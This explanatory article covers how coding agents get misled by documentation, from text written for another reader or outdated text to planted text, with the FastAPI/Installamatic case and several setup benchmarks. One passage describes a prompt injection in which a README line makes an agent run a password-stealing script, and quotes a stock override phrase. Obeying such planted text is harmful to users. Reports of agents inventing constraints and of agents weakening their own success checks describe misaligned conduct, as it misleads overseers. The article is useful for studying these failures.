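# How irrelevant or misleading documentation leads AI agents into wrong actions

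## How agents use documentation, and four ways it can mislead them

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on a large amount of text to produce more text) that acts in steps. It has tools for reading files, running commands or browsing the web, and it receives the result of each step before producing the next. Programmers use agents to install, repair and extend software. For that work, agents read documentation such as the project's introductory page, its manuals and any notes the developers have left. Sometimes this documentation leads them to act wrongly.

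The text itself may be at fault, because it is out of date or because an attacker wrote it. But a passage that is accurate and useful to the person or program it was written for can still lead an agent to do the wrong thing.

### The agent loop

Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, follows one request through OpenAI's agent, Codex. A user asks for an architecture diagram to be added to a project's README. The software around the model, known as the harness, puts this request and a description of the available tools into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model cannot open the file itself, so it outputs a request for a tool call, here the command `cat README.md`, which prints the file. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt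 and sends the whole prompt back. The model can now use the README's contents to request an edit. The loop continues until the model produces a message to the user with no further tool request.

A model's context is all the text available to it at a given step. Text normally stays in the context from one step to the next. Anthropic explains that in its own agent, instructions, conversation, tool requests and tool outputs all accumulate. A passage that the agent opened at its second step is therefore normally still there at its twentieth, even if it proved irrelevant. In long sessions, however, the harness replaces the older part of the context with a summary when the context nears its maximum size, and detailed instructions from early in the session can be lost.

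The loop also gives the agent a chance to correct itself. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, from December 2024, stresses that agents need "ground truth" from their surroundings at each step, such as the result of a command. If an instruction in a manual produces an error message, the agent can try something else, but no error appears when the instruction works and was the wrong one to follow.

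### READMEs, contributing files and agent instruction files

A software project is usually kept in a repository, a folder of code and other files together with a record of their changes. Its introductory file, the README, serves both people who want to use the project and people who want to contribute to it. GitHub's *About the repository README file* says that the README is often the first item a visitor sees, and that it should contain only what developers need "to get started using and contributing to your project". *Make a README*, a guide for people writing one, also says the file should explain how to install and use the project and how to collaborate on it. In *GitHub project README files*, Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system, compromises by asking for a basic section on running the code locally, for its own developers and for outsiders who might offer a change,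 and a separate file called HACKING for anything more complicated.

The contributing file, usually CONTRIBUTING.md, is for people who want to change the project. It explains how to set up the code, test it and submit the result. According to GitHub's *Setting guidelines for repository contributors*, the file can be in the main folder, the `docs` folder or the `.github` folder, and the website links to it whenever someone reports a problem or proposes a change. Human contributors therefore see the link when they need the file, but an agent working on a downloaded copy of the repository doesn't, so it has to find the file and work out who it is for.

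Agent instruction files are newer. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and Kashiwa, 2025) calls them agent context files and describes their content as persistent, project-level instructions. The most general format is AGENTS.md. Its maintainers describe it as a README for agents, a place for build steps, tests and conventions that would clutter a README or mean little to human contributors. They count more than 60,000 open-source projects that use it. Claude Code loads its own equivalent, CLAUDE.md, at the start of every session, before the agent looks at anything else.

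Such a file guides an agent but doesn't bind it the way a settings file binds a program. Under the AGENTS.md format's rule for conflicts, the file closest to the code being edited wins, and the user's own request overrides everything. But Anthropic explains that Claude Code joins the CLAUDE.md files it finds into one text, with the closest ones last, and that the model treats them as context, not enforced configuration. If two instructions contradict each other, the model may pick one arbitrarily.

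All of this documentation reaches the model in the same way, as text in one context. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists the conversation, file contents, command output and CLAUDE.md as sharing that context. Some of this text is labelled. In Codex, according to Bolin, each message in the initial prompt carries a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in falling order of priority), and a README that the agent opens is marked as tool output. Developers can train a model to give some labels more weight than others, but nothing guarantees that it will. The underlying reason, according to David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), is that a language model only predicts the next piece of text from the text so far and has no built-in distinction between instructions and data.

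### An invented project with three readers

For example, suppose a Python library called tidetable calculates tide times for British ports and has a README with three sections.

```
INSTALLATION
  pip install tidetable

CONTRIBUTING
  In a copy of the source code, install the test tools:
  pip install -e ".[test]"
  Then run the tests:
  pytest

RELEASING
  Raise the version number in pyproject.toml, then:
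  python -m build
  twine upload dist/*
```

The installation section uses `pip`, which installs Python packages, to fetch the published version of tidetable. In the contributing section, the option `-e` makes Python use the source code in the current folder, so that a contributor's edits take effect at once, and `[test]` adds the tools for running tests. The release commands package the library and upload it to the public index from which everyone else installs it. All of these commands are correct, but which of them an agent should run depends on what its user has asked for.

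| The user's request | Right commands | What can happen with another section's commands |
|---|---|---|
| Write a script that prints tomorrow's high tides at Dover | `pip install tidetable` | With the contributor's commands, the script depends on a folder of unreleased code and breaks if someone deletes the folder |
| Repair a bug that makes the library round times down | `pip install -e ".[test]"`, then `pytest` | With the user's command, the test tools are missing, and Python may load the published copy and ignore the repair |
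| Publish version 1.4 | Raise the version number, then `python -m build` and `twine upload dist/*` | With the contributor's commands alone, the tests pass and no user receives the new version |

These mistakes vary widely in how much harm they do. An agent that installs a few unnecessary test tools wastes some disk space, but one that also runs the release commands at the end of the README while fixing the bug releases unreviewed code to the public.

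### Four kinds of misleading text

The Dover script shows how text **written for another reader** can mislead an agent. An agent looks for a way to install tidetable, finds the contributing section and follows it. Every command succeeds, and the script prints the right times. The user discovers only later that the script won't run on another computer. Proofreading the README would not reveal the problem, because the contributing section is exactly right for the agent repairing the bug and just doesn't suit the task of installing tidetable. An agent made a similar mistake with the README of FastAPI, a Python framework for building web services.

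Other text is **wrong or out of date**, whoever reads it. Suppose the developers rename the group of test tools from `test` to `dev` but forget to update the README. Given the old name, `pip` prints a warning and installs the library without the tools, and the agent discovers the problem at the next step, when `pytest` is missing. This case is fairly benign because the loop exposes the error. But suppose the README also still gives tide heights in feet, although the library switched to metres two versions ago. Nothing fails when the agent writes a script that labels metres as feet, and the wrong heights could endanger a sailor who trusts them. Claude Code can audit agent instruction files for outdated content, and Anthropic's list of problems includes contradictory files and references to commands that no longer exist. Such an audit can probably catch a missing command much more easily than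 a wrong unit.

Text can also be **correct but unneeded**. Tidetable might have an instruction in its AGENTS.md to run the full test suite on five versions of Python before finishing. This is sensible after a change to the calculations, and it is meant for the right reader. But if the user has asked for a spelling correction in the README, the agent spends twenty minutes testing code it hasn't touched. The maintainers of AGENTS.md confirm that agents will try to run the checks a file lists and fix any failures before they finish, so each extra line can create extra work. DAPLab, a laboratory at Columbia University, reports a related complaint that when a whole project has a single file, an agent adjusting the look of a web page also has to read the rules for database indexes. DAPLab argues that a README serves agents less well than human developers, who skip what they don't need. Its article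 gives one worked example and no measurements, and it promotes the laboratory's own tool for generating such files.

The remaining kind is text **planted by an attacker**. A stranger proposes improvements to tidetable's README, and the maintainers accept them, including a new instruction in the contributing section to download the latest harbour data with a particular script before running the tests. The script copies the user's passwords. Security researchers call it indirect prompt injection when an attacker who has no direct access to an AI system writes something that the system later processes and treats as an instruction. David C gives the example of a job application with hidden text ordering the recruiter's model to approve the candidate. A README is, if anything, a better hiding place, because it normally consists of commands from strangers and the planted line needs no suspicious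 wording such as "ignore previous instructions". David C also warns against filters that look for known phrases, since an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways.

These kinds can overlap. The harbour-data line, for example, is planted text disguised as advice to contributors. The distinction matters because a remedy for one kind may do nothing for another. Correcting errors in the documentation doesn't help when the passage that misleads an agent is accurate. A heading that reads "for contributors only" might keep an agent from installing test tools by mistake, but an attacker can write under any heading.

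### Distractors and irrelevant content

Misleading text also varies in how closely it resembles the text the agent needs. *Context Rot* (2025), by the AI retrieval company Chroma, separates distractors from irrelevant content. Distractors are on the same topic as the right answer but do not quite answer the question, while irrelevant content is unrelated to both. In Chroma's example, the question is about the best writing advice someone got from a college classmate. A sentence about the best advice from a college *professor* is a distractor, while an essay on another subject is irrelevant content.

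For the agent writing the Dover script, the contributor's installation command in tidetable's README is a distractor because it begins with the same two words as the right command and also installs a working copy of the library. A list of the project's sponsors would be irrelevant content because it would take up room, but nobody could mistake it for an installation command. Text written for another reader and old commands next to their replacements are usually distractors. Unneeded text can be either a distractor or irrelevant content.

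An agent can't tell from wording alone which passage is the right one. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (Qin and Xie, 2026), a set of tests for how coding agents find files, counts a file as relevant if reading it would materially help the agent take the next correct step, even when it looks nothing like the request. A search of the README for "install" turns up both the command for users and the one for contributors, and the agent has to consider what its user is trying to do to choose between them.

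### Three points of failure

If the agent fails to fix the rounding bug, the documentation may have caused the failure at any of three points.

The agent may never have found the right passage. For example, it may have read only the README when the contributing section had moved to a file deep in the `docs` folder. The passage may also not exist, in which case the agent should recognize this and stop searching.

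It may have found the passage and chosen another. Both installation commands were in its context, and it ran the user's.

The agent may also have chosen the right instruction but carried it out badly. It might drop the quotation marks from `pip install -e ".[test]"`, which causes some shells to treat the square brackets as a search pattern and reject the command. Or it might install everything correctly and then write a poor repair, which can't fairly be blamed on the documentation.

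Most evaluations of coding agents report a success rate, the share of attempts that pass some final test. An agent that fails four attempts in ten gets the same success rate whether it overlooked the passage, chose wrongly or made a typing error each time. But the first problem calls for better organised files, the second for clearer labels and the third perhaps for a more capable model. Qin and Xie make the same objection to judging agents only by the finished code, since a failure can come from retrieval, reasoning, editing or validation.

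A successful result can also hide a mistake. The Dover script prints the correct tides even when installed the contributor's way, so it passes any test that checks only its output. *ContextBench* (2026), another set of tests for coding agents, adds that high success rates may come from trial and error.

Telling these failures apart requires a record of what the agent did. *ContextBench* logs every piece of code an agent inspects and requires the agent to declare which pieces it considers essential before it submits its work. Both lists are then compared with one drawn up by experienced developers. The comparisons separate code the agent never found, which is missing from the log, from code it found but passed over, which is in the log but not in the declaration. The second comparison is weaker evidence than the first because the declaration is the agent's own account of what mattered. With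 documentation, there is often stronger evidence, because the log also includes the commands the agent ran. In tidetable's case, those commands show which section the agent followed.

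## The FastAPI README: an agent follows instructions written for another reader

FastAPI's README has an "Installation" section for programmers who want to build something with the framework. An agent that was supposed to set up FastAPI's own source code and run its tests followed that section and failed. *Beyond pip install* (Milliken, Kang and Yoo, 2024) gives the case as an example of irrelevant information leading to a wrong result. In Chroma's terms, the section is a distractor rather than irrelevant content, because it does explain how to install FastAPI.

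### How Installamatic works

Milliken and colleagues tested whether an agent could install an arbitrary Python project, given only its repository. They chose 40 popular, actively developed projects from GitHub and worked out by hand how to install each one. They built an agent, Installamatic, and ran it ten times on every project. The agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model that OpenAI released in July 2024.

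For each project, Installamatic has to write a Dockerfile, a list of instructions that a program called Docker uses to build a container. A container is a sealed-off environment with its own files and software. A typical Dockerfile starts from a bare Linux system with Python, copies in the project's code, installs the dependencies (the other packages the code needs) and runs a command, which in this study had to run the project's tests. A container starts out nearly empty, so any package the Dockerfile doesn't install will usually be missing. An attempt succeeded if the tests ran and at least one passed. Milliken and colleagues didn't require every test to pass because some fail for unrelated reasons, such as a missing key for an outside service.

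The agent begins by gathering documentation. It sees the names of the files in the project's main folder, writes a short plan and then uses a tool to list another folder, open a file or check that a file exists. If it opens a structured file such as a README, it receives only the section headings and has to request a section by name to read the text. Milliken and colleagues added this feature to keep distracting text away from the agent. The agent records each file that seems relevant to installing or testing the project, and stops when it decides that it has searched enough.

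In the second stage, the agent can reopen only the files it recorded earlier. It summarises them, writes the Dockerfile from the summary and submits it. The software around the agent then builds the container in a virtual machine, where a harmful command can do little damage.

If the build fails or no test passes, a repair loop starts. A new instance of the agent, with no memory of the earlier stages, receives the Dockerfile and the log of the failed build. It explains the error, looks through any files it considers relevant and writes a corrected Dockerfile. After two unsuccessful repairs, the attempt counts as a failure. These repairs produced most of Installamatic's successes. The first Dockerfile worked in 10.5% of all attempts, and the success rate rose to 21.3% after one repair and 28.8% after two. Installamatic installed 21 of the 40 projects at least once in ten attempts.

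### What went wrong with FastAPI

Two installation commands matter here.

```
For people building with FastAPI:
  pip install "fastapi[standard]"

For people working on FastAPI itself:
  pip install -r requirements.txt
```

The README's command installs the published version of FastAPI with a standard set of optional packages, `fastapi[standard]`. The other command installs everything on a list that the developers keep in the repository. Installamatic needed the second command, but its Dockerfile used the README's. The build reached the tests, then failed because pytest, the program that runs them, was missing. Pytest doesn't come with `fastapi[standard]`, or with Pydantic or Starlette, two libraries FastAPI depends on.

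In the FastAPI case, instructions for users misled an agent doing a contributor's job. This reverses the tidetable example, where instructions for contributors misled an agent working for a user. The Dover script in that example ran despite the mistake, but instructions for users tend to leave out programs a contributor needs, so a command soon fails and the missing program's name appears in the log.

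Installamatic's repair loop may not fix this error. The log shows that pytest is missing, and the obvious repair is to add `pip install pytest`. But that installs none of the other packages on the developers' list, so the next build may well stop at another missing package, and the agent has only two repairs. It would be better for the agent to work out why the Dockerfile followed the README. The fresh instance can open the requirements file, but it starts from an error message that shows which package is missing and not why the Dockerfile left it out.

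The case illustrates the mistake but doesn't show how common it is. Milliken and colleagues made 400 attempts but print only one Dockerfile with this error, and they don't count how many others had it. They also didn't run a controlled test that changed only the README. They conclude only that agents "may be susceptible to misunderstanding the intention of this document". The most common cause of failure that they could confirm was documentation that left out a necessary command or option. For example, the tests for NoneBot2, a chatbot framework, need packages that are installed only with the `--all-extras` option, which the relevant documentation doesn't mention.

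### Setup failures without a misleading passage

A missing test tool isn't enough to show that an agent followed the wrong section. *SetupBench* (Arora, Jang and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) found that agents often left development tools uninstalled. The benchmark has 93 tasks, each starting from a bare Linux system. Given a plain-language description of the task, the agent has to install packages, resolve conflicts between them, set up databases or start background services. A fixed command then checks the result. OpenHands, a widely used coding agent, succeeded in 38.9% to 57.4% of the repository setup tasks and 20.0% to 53.3% of the local database tasks, depending on the model it used.

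Besides omitting tools, the agents invented constraints. They also made changes that didn't last beyond their session, so a person taking over would find the setup broken. Between 38% and 89% of their actions were unnecessary compared with the best human approach.

The missing tools resemble the FastAPI failure, but these categories describe what an agent did, not why. An agent can omit pytest because it followed instructions meant for users, because it never opened the file that lists the test tools, or because it stopped once the library loaded. The invented constraints are even weaker evidence of misleading documentation, since an agent can make up a requirement that no text suggested. SetupBench therefore shows that agents often omit what a developer needs, but not how often a README is the cause.

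Some setup failures have other causes. *Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that work on the command line, describes a SetupBench task in which an agent had to build Prometheus, a monitoring program written in Go. The agent kept switching between installing Go, downloading dependencies, changing network settings and clearing cache locks. Many of its attempts timed out or ended in a failed download, and it never got the program working. A clearer README probably wouldn't have helped much.

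*EnvBench* (Eliseeva, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2025) contains a closer comparison, because it involves Installamatic and the same model. The README of tablib, a library for handling tables of data, has no explicit installation instructions that could have misled the agent. The project's configuration file, `pyproject.toml`, requires Python 3.9 or later, but Installamatic chose Python 3.8.18. It also tried to install the dependencies with `apt`, which installs packages for the whole Linux system, instead of `pip`, and its script stopped with an error. Another agent, which could run commands and see the results, read the configuration file, picked a suitable version of Python and succeeded.

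Eliseeva and colleagues also sent GPT-4o-mini a single request, with the project's main files in the prompt and no further exploration. The resulting script ran without errors, but it installed unnecessary test packages and left out some optional packages that the task needed.

### Why the agent may have followed the wrong section

The simplest explanation for the FastAPI failure is that Installamatic was looking for information about installation, and the README had a section called "Installation". The agent's design may have made the mistake more likely, since it sees a README's headings before any of the text under them. It could request the section without reading the surrounding description of what FastAPI is for, which a person skimming the page would see. The task was also a little ambiguous. Most programmers asked to "install FastAPI" would run the command in the README, which is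 wrong here only because the task required running the tests.

The README may also not have made clear who the section was for. Milliken and colleagues think a human developer might see at once whether it applied to them. A command that installs the published package is a strong hint to someone who knows how Python projects work, but the section doesn't name its intended reader. Other projects have this problem too. Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *BootstrapAgent* that READMEs may describe how to use a package but not how to set it up for development.

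These two explanations suggest different remedies. If the heading misled the agent, changing it to "Add FastAPI to your project" should help. If the agent didn't know who the section was for, adding a sentence that directs contributors to another file might help more. Nobody has tried either change on this case. *Process-Level Trajectory Evaluation for Environment Configuration in Software Engineering Agents* (Kuang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents handle errors planted in READMEs, but FastAPI's section contains no error.

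Another possibility is that the agent went wrong because the right instructions were somewhere else. The README was easy to find and written in full sentences, whereas `requirements.txt` is a bare list. Installamatic works in two stages, and if the agent recorded the README but not the requirements file in the first, it couldn't open the requirements file while writing its first Dockerfile. Across their 40 projects, Milliken and colleagues found that scattered documentation was associated with lower success.

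Other studies support the view that prose alone is a poor guide to setting up a project. *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks* (2025) introduces SetupAgent, an agent that reads both text files and the configuration files that projects use to test every change automatically. SetupAgent set up 44 projects with all its features, 33 with the configuration files alone, and 15 with the text files alone. This makes sense because an automatic testing service has to do the same job as Installamatic, and its configuration files contain the commands for that job without a section for users. When Fu and colleagues removed the stage in which their agent collects evidence from READMEs, configuration files and build scripts, its success rate on Installamatic's 40 projects fell from 95% to 70%.

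Installamatic did badly when Eliseeva and colleagues ran it without its repair loop on a much larger collection of projects. They suspect that its prompts steer it towards documents in ordinary language, and that such documents are worse in less popular projects. This is a reasonable guess, but the evidence is uneven. Installamatic set up at most 20 of 665 Java and Kotlin projects, compared with 74 for the single request to a model, but on 329 Python projects the best scores were nearly the same, at 16 and 18. A general weakness in finding the right files also doesn't establish that the agent overlooked FastAPI's requirements file, since it might have seen both sources and preferred the README.

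Finally, the model may simply have been too weak. GPT-4o-mini also made plainer mistakes, including a typo that the repair loop corrected in the Dockerfile for beets, a program for organising music. Milliken and colleagues tested no other model, so their results can't show whether a better one would have noticed that the section was meant for users. Newer agents, some of which use the same model, provide indirect evidence.

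### Repository setup in 2026

Agents have become much better at installing Installamatic's 40 projects. *HerAgent* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) divides the work into blocks, such as installing system packages, installing the project's dependencies and preparing the test tools. Its agent, also called HerAgent, checks each block before starting the next and saves a copy of the container after each successful one. If a later block fails because of an earlier mistake, the agent can return to a copy saved before the mistake and continue from there.

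| Source | Agent and model | Projects installed, out of 40 | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milliken and colleagues | Installamatic, GPT-4o-mini | 21, in at least one of ten attempts | 28.8% |
| Li and colleagues | HerAgent, GPT-4o-mini | 34, in at least one of three attempts | 69% |
| Li and colleagues | HerAgent, GPT-5.4 | 37, in at least one of three attempts | 80% |
| Fu and colleagues | BootstrapAgent, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38, in a single run | 95% |

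Installamatic had ten attempts at each project and HerAgent only three, so the comparison by number of projects understates the improvement. The last row uses a different test, in which BootstrapAgent writes its own commands for checking that a project works, and these must succeed in a fresh container. The agent could cheat by making the check easier, so Fu and colleagues compare each revised check with the original plan. They caught two such cases among the 40 projects.

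The second row is the most informative about the FastAPI case. With the same model, HerAgent succeeded more than twice as often per attempt, so the model's weakness can't account for most of Installamatic's failures. HerAgent's design might also prevent this failure even if the agent is no better at understanding who a section is for. It looks for evidence about tests and installation separately, and almost every plan it made included a block for test tools. An agent that always prepares the test tools is likely to install pytest even if it has followed the instructions for users.

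Stronger models do help in some settings. On the 54 SetupBench tasks that involve setting up a repository, HerAgent's success rate rose from 70.4% with GPT-4.1 to 90.7% with GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026. OpenHands's rate rose from 46.3% with GPT-4.1 to 57.4% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But *SETUPX* (Zhou, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found no benefit from switching models. Its agent set up 92 of 100 Python projects with Qwen3.5-plus and the same number with Claude Opus 4.6, which cost more than ten times as much.

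SetupX keeps a library of repairs that worked on other projects, and it can undo several steps at once if a repair doesn't work. Without the library, it set up 82 of 100 projects. With the same Qwen model, Claude Code set up 73 of them and ExecutionAgent, a specialised setup agent, set up 59. The test was stricter than most because one agent, the "prosecutor", searched each finished setup for faults, including in a sample of the commands described in the README, and another, the "judge", checked each accusation. Zhou and colleagues designed both the test and SetupX, though, so an outside comparison would be more convincing.

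The 92% isn't directly comparable with the results from 2025, when the best agent that Eliseeva and colleagues tested set up 6.69% of their Python projects. Both studies took their projects from the same collection, but Eliseeva and colleagues removed every project that a simple fixed script could set up, and they counted a single unresolved import as a failure. Even scripts by experienced programmers passed that check for only two-thirds of a sample of 30 projects. Zhou and colleagues chose projects with tests, classed 44 of the 100 as easy and excused faults in the projects themselves.

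The problem isn't solved for every language either. *EnvPilot* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026), whose agent also draws on a library of past repairs, reports a 75% success rate on the first attempt for 112 projects in nine programming languages. Zhou and colleagues tested the coding agent Qwen Code on 22 harder tasks, each involving several connected repositories. Its incomplete setups still repeatedly lacked pytest, or stopped once the tests could be found but before any had run.

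Li and colleagues sorted 904 failed attempts into seven categories by cause, but none of the categories is for misleading documentation, so it is hard to tell how many of today's failures begin with instructions written for another reader. Incomplete dependencies accounted for 45.6% of the failures and conflicts between dependencies for another 17.5%. The rest were divided among mistakes in the scripts, unsuitable tests, missing system tools and a few smaller groups. The FastAPI attempt would presumably have been counted under incomplete dependencies, together with attempts in which the agent read the right instructions but left something out.

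## Forty Python projects: how scattered documentation affects what agents find

Python projects have no agreed place to keep installation instructions, so an agent has to find them before it can follow them. Milliken and colleagues recorded where each of their 40 projects kept its instructions and compared these layouts with Installamatic's results. They conclude that documentation suits agents better when it is in fewer files and folders. Their figures only partly support this, because Installamatic found more of the documentation when it was easy to reach, but finding it made little difference to whether the installation worked.

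### Where projects keep their installation instructions

Milliken and colleagues divided GitHub projects with at least 1,000 stars, which users give to projects they like, into four bands. From each band, they took the ten most recently updated projects that had a folder of tests. They then searched all forty by hand for relevant documents, which they defined as those that explicitly described installing the project's dependencies and running its tests. The section of FastAPI's README that misled the agent doesn't meet this definition.

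The relevant documents had 29 different file paths and 18 different names, even ignoring differences in capital letters, hyphens and file type. Contributing files held relevant information in 40% of the projects and READMEs in 35%, and no other name appeared more than three times. An agent that opens only the README finds nothing relevant in about two-thirds of the projects. Opening the contributing file as well helps a lot, but at least ten projects had nothing relevant in either file. At most seven projects had no relevant documentation at all, so at least three had it elsewhere. Many projects also publish their manuals on a separate website. The website's source files are sometimes in the project's `docs` folder, where an agent can read them if it looks there.

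An agent that misses a project's documentation can't fall back on a standard procedure. Milliken and colleagues sorted the installation and testing steps into 17 types, such as installing from a requirements list or running the tests with pytest, and found that the 40 projects needed 31 different combinations.

*SWE-rebench* (2025), which describes an automated way of collecting programming tasks, includes an example of scattered documentation. A model wrote an installation recipe for one Python project from three files. It took the supported versions of Python from `setup.py` and `README.rst`, and the installation command from `README.rst` and `DEVELOPMENT.md`. A list of extra packages for developers was only in `DEVELOPMENT.md`, so an agent that looked only for a README and a contributing file would miss it.

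### Visibility, informativity and recall

Milliken and colleagues defined three measures to compare layouts. Visibility is how easy the documentation is to find, informativity is how much of the answer it contains, and recall is how much of it the agent found.

```
visibility    = 1 / (folders + files the agent must go through
                     to reach every relevant document)

informativity = lines of a correct Dockerfile that also appear
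                in the relevant documents / all lines of that Dockerfile

recall        = relevant documents the agent found
                / all relevant documents
```

Suppose tidetable, the invented library for calculating tide times, keeps everything a contributor needs in its README. The agent sees the contents of the main folder from the start, so it has to open no folders and one file, and the visibility is 1/(0 + 1) = 1. Now suppose the developers split the same instructions into three files in two folders.

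```
docs/setup.md
docs/testing.md
requirements/development.md

visibility = 1 / (2 + 3) = 0.2
```

If the agent finds only `docs/setup.md`, its recall is one-third. If a correct Dockerfile for tidetable has five lines and two of them appear word for word in these documents, the informativity is 0.4. Even complete documentation usually scores below 1, because a Dockerfile also has lines that few manuals would include, such as the one naming the base system.

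Visibility is a crude measure. Moving the README into its own folder would halve its visibility, from 1 to 0.5, whereas adding a sixth item to the five above would lower visibility only from 0.2 to 0.17. An agent's difficulties may not grow in the same way. The measure also ignores names, though a file called `setup.md` is surely easier to find than one called `notes2.md`.

Milliken and colleagues plotted these measures against each other, with one point for each project, and gave a coefficient for each plot.

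| Compared measures | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Visibility and recall | 0.886 |
| Recall and success rate | 0.309 |
| Visibility and success rate | 0.294 |
| Informativity and success rate, with the relevant documents supplied | 0.419 |

The coefficients labeled as correlations in the plots are probably slopes, because Milliken and colleagues calculated them with polyfit, a function that fits a line or curve to a set of points. A slope of 0.886 means that the line is steep, but unlike a correlation coefficient of 0.886, it doesn't show that the points lie close to the line. If the coefficients are slopes, the agent's predicted recall is about 0.71 higher with tidetable's single README than with the three scattered files, and its predicted success rate is about 24 percentage points higher.

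The prediction would be reliable only if the layout itself caused the difference, and it may not. A small library often has a single README and installs with one command, while a large one tends to have many documentation folders and a complicated installation. The agent would do worse on the large library even if all its instructions were in one file. Milliken and colleagues concede that they couldn't measure how complicated each installation was. As a rough substitute, they separated the projects that need extra options, packages or commands from the rest, and concluded that this complexity affected success more than anything else they examined. Visibility and recall are also undefined for a project with no relevant documents, and Milliken and colleagues don't explain how they plotted such projects. If they plotted them as zeros on both measures, that could make the first line steeper.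 Forty projects is also a small sample, as Li and colleagues point out when they criticise earlier evaluations of setup agents.

Installamatic's recall was zero on 11 of the 40 projects. Six of those had no relevant documents to find. The other five are the clearest evidence that the agent had trouble finding documents, because it made ten attempts on them and never recorded a document that would have helped.

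### What happened when the agent received every relevant document

In a second experiment, Milliken and colleagues gave Installamatic all the documents they had marked as relevant. It succeeded in 34.7% of its attempts, compared with 28.8% when it had to find them itself. They describe this as a relative increase of roughly 20% and conclude that failing to find the documents substantially lowers the success rate.

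But the lower average covers all 40 projects, while the higher one covers only the 34 that had relevant documents to supply. The six omitted projects were also unusually hard for the agent, which never installed any of them except tqdm, a progress bar library.

When the same 34 projects are compared, the gain from supplying the documents is between one and four percentage points, not six. Without the documents, the agent made ten attempts at each of 40 projects, and the published success rate of 28.8% means that 115 of those 400 attempts succeeded. Between one and ten of the successes were with tqdm, so the agent succeeded 105 to 114 times on the 34 projects, or in 31% to 34% of 340 attempts. With the documents supplied, it succeeded 118 times, or in 35% of attempts.

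Counting projects instead of attempts reverses the result. Installamatic installed 18 of the 34 projects at least once when it received the documents, and 20 when it had to look for them. Milliken and colleagues attribute the better results that several projects had without the supplied documents to chance, which is reasonable with only ten attempts at each project. But chance could also account for much of the overall gain from supplying the documents.

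The paper gives the number of projects without relevant documentation as seven in one passage and six in another. Six is more likely, because it leaves 34 projects, and 34.7% corresponds to 118 of their 340 attempts but to no whole number out of the 330 that seven would leave. If seven is right, the gain is even smaller. The paper also gives 21 out of 40 as 55%, when it is 52.5%.

The documents helped so little partly because some of them lacked a necessary step. For example, the tests for Qlib, a financial research library, have to run from inside the test folder, but its documentation doesn't mention this. The agent could also make up for a poor search later, since the repair loop let it open any file in the project. And it often made mistakes in the Dockerfile that were unrelated to what it had read.

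The experiment also puts a rough limit on the harm done by misleading files. When Milliken and colleagues gave the agent only the relevant documents, they supplied any it had missed and removed irrelevant ones it might have recorded, including any README with instructions only for users. Together, these changes rescued at most about four attempts in a hundred. Misleading text could still have done harm, because a relevant document can contain a section for another reader, but most of Installamatic's failures must have had other causes.

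The documents' content may have mattered more than their location. With all of them supplied, the agent did better on projects with higher informativity, and the trend line was steeper for projects that needed extra steps (0.495) than for the others (0.35). This makes sense, because a model can guess `pip install -r requirements.txt` without help but is unlikely to guess an unusual option. Milliken and colleagues recommend that maintainers include the actual commands in their instructions. But their measure counts only exact lines, so it can't be used to tell whether commands work better than prose. For example, a sentence telling contributors to run the tests from the test folder would add nothing to a project's score.

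### Reading the headings first

The right file can still contain a lot of text meant for other readers, so Installamatic shows the agent a file's headings before its text. For tidetable's README, the headings would be "Installation", "Contributing" and "Releasing".

An agent repairing the rounding bug could then open the contributing section without loading the release commands into its context. It would be less likely to run those commands by mistake and would use fewer tokens, the words and pieces of words that model providers charge for. Milliken and colleagues were concerned about cost because their agent decided how much to read, and long documentation or ambiguous file names could lead it to open more files than necessary.

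The disadvantage, as the FastAPI case suggests, is that the agent has to choose a section from a word or two. An agent that read all of tidetable's README would see both installation commands and might wonder why there were two. If it sees only the headings, it can open the first section, find a command that looks right and stop. Accurate headings therefore help the agent skip distractors, but misleading ones can lead it to skip the text that would have corrected its mistake. Milliken and colleagues didn't test Installamatic without this feature, so nobody knows whether it helped overall.

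### Discarding sections meant for other uses

Zhang, Bajaj and colleagues (2025), in *Build-Bench*, let a model read the text first and then discard what the task doesn't need. Their benchmark is about compiling C and C++ projects, which means turning the source code into a program a computer can run. They picked 385 projects at random from GitHub projects with at least 50 stars, and human experts compiled 148 of them. Build instructions existed for 136 of the 148, but 39 projects kept theirs outside the repository.

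Their agent, OSS-Build-Agent, starts with the README. A model extracts the instructions for compiling the project and judges whether they are sufficient. If they aren't, it picks up to three promising links, reads those pages and judges again, for at most three rounds. The prompt tells the model to leave out anything not directly related to building from source, including licences, community support, material about contributing, and installation instructions "for other use cases (such as Python etc.)".

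This filter is meant to prevent the kind of mistake that Installamatic made with FastAPI. Many C++ libraries also come in a Python version, and their READMEs may begin with a `pip install` command that downloads a prebuilt copy without compiling anything. The filter should remove that command before it reaches the part of the agent that writes the build commands. A vague heading should also do less harm than it would to an agent choosing from a list of headings, because the model reads the section before judging it.

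But such a filter suits only the task it was written for. In the 40 Python projects, the instructions that Installamatic needed were most often in the contributing file, and a model told to leave out material about contributing might well have discarded them. The contributing files of some C++ projects presumably explain how to compile the code too. The filter's mistakes are also harder to reverse than Installamatic's. Installamatic can go back and open another section, but the part of OSS-Build-Agent that writes commands works from the extracted instructions and would have to reopen the files to recover anything the filter had dropped.

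Zhang and colleagues tested the whole search process but not the filter separately. An attempt succeeded if it produced every program file on a list drawn up by experts. With o3-mini, a small reasoning model from early 2025, the agent compiled 48.0% of the projects from the README alone, 63.1% with the search, and 68.2% when given the correct instructions in the prompt.

Looking beyond the README was well worth it, but a perfect search would have raised the success rate only about five percentage points above what the agent achieved with its own search. Even that difference is uncertain, because success rates ranged from 45.6% to 58.8% across three identical runs with another model, GPT-4o.

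One model, Qwen3 Coder, did much worse with the search, falling from 57.4% to 34.2%. It specialises in programming, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that such a model may be weaker at understanding documentation. Qwen3 Coder reached the correct source of instructions for 72.8% of the projects, the same share as o3-mini, so whatever went wrong must have happened after that.

Every model had more trouble with documentation outside the repository. In a test on 18 projects whose instructions were on external pages, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the right page for five and GPT-4o for one.
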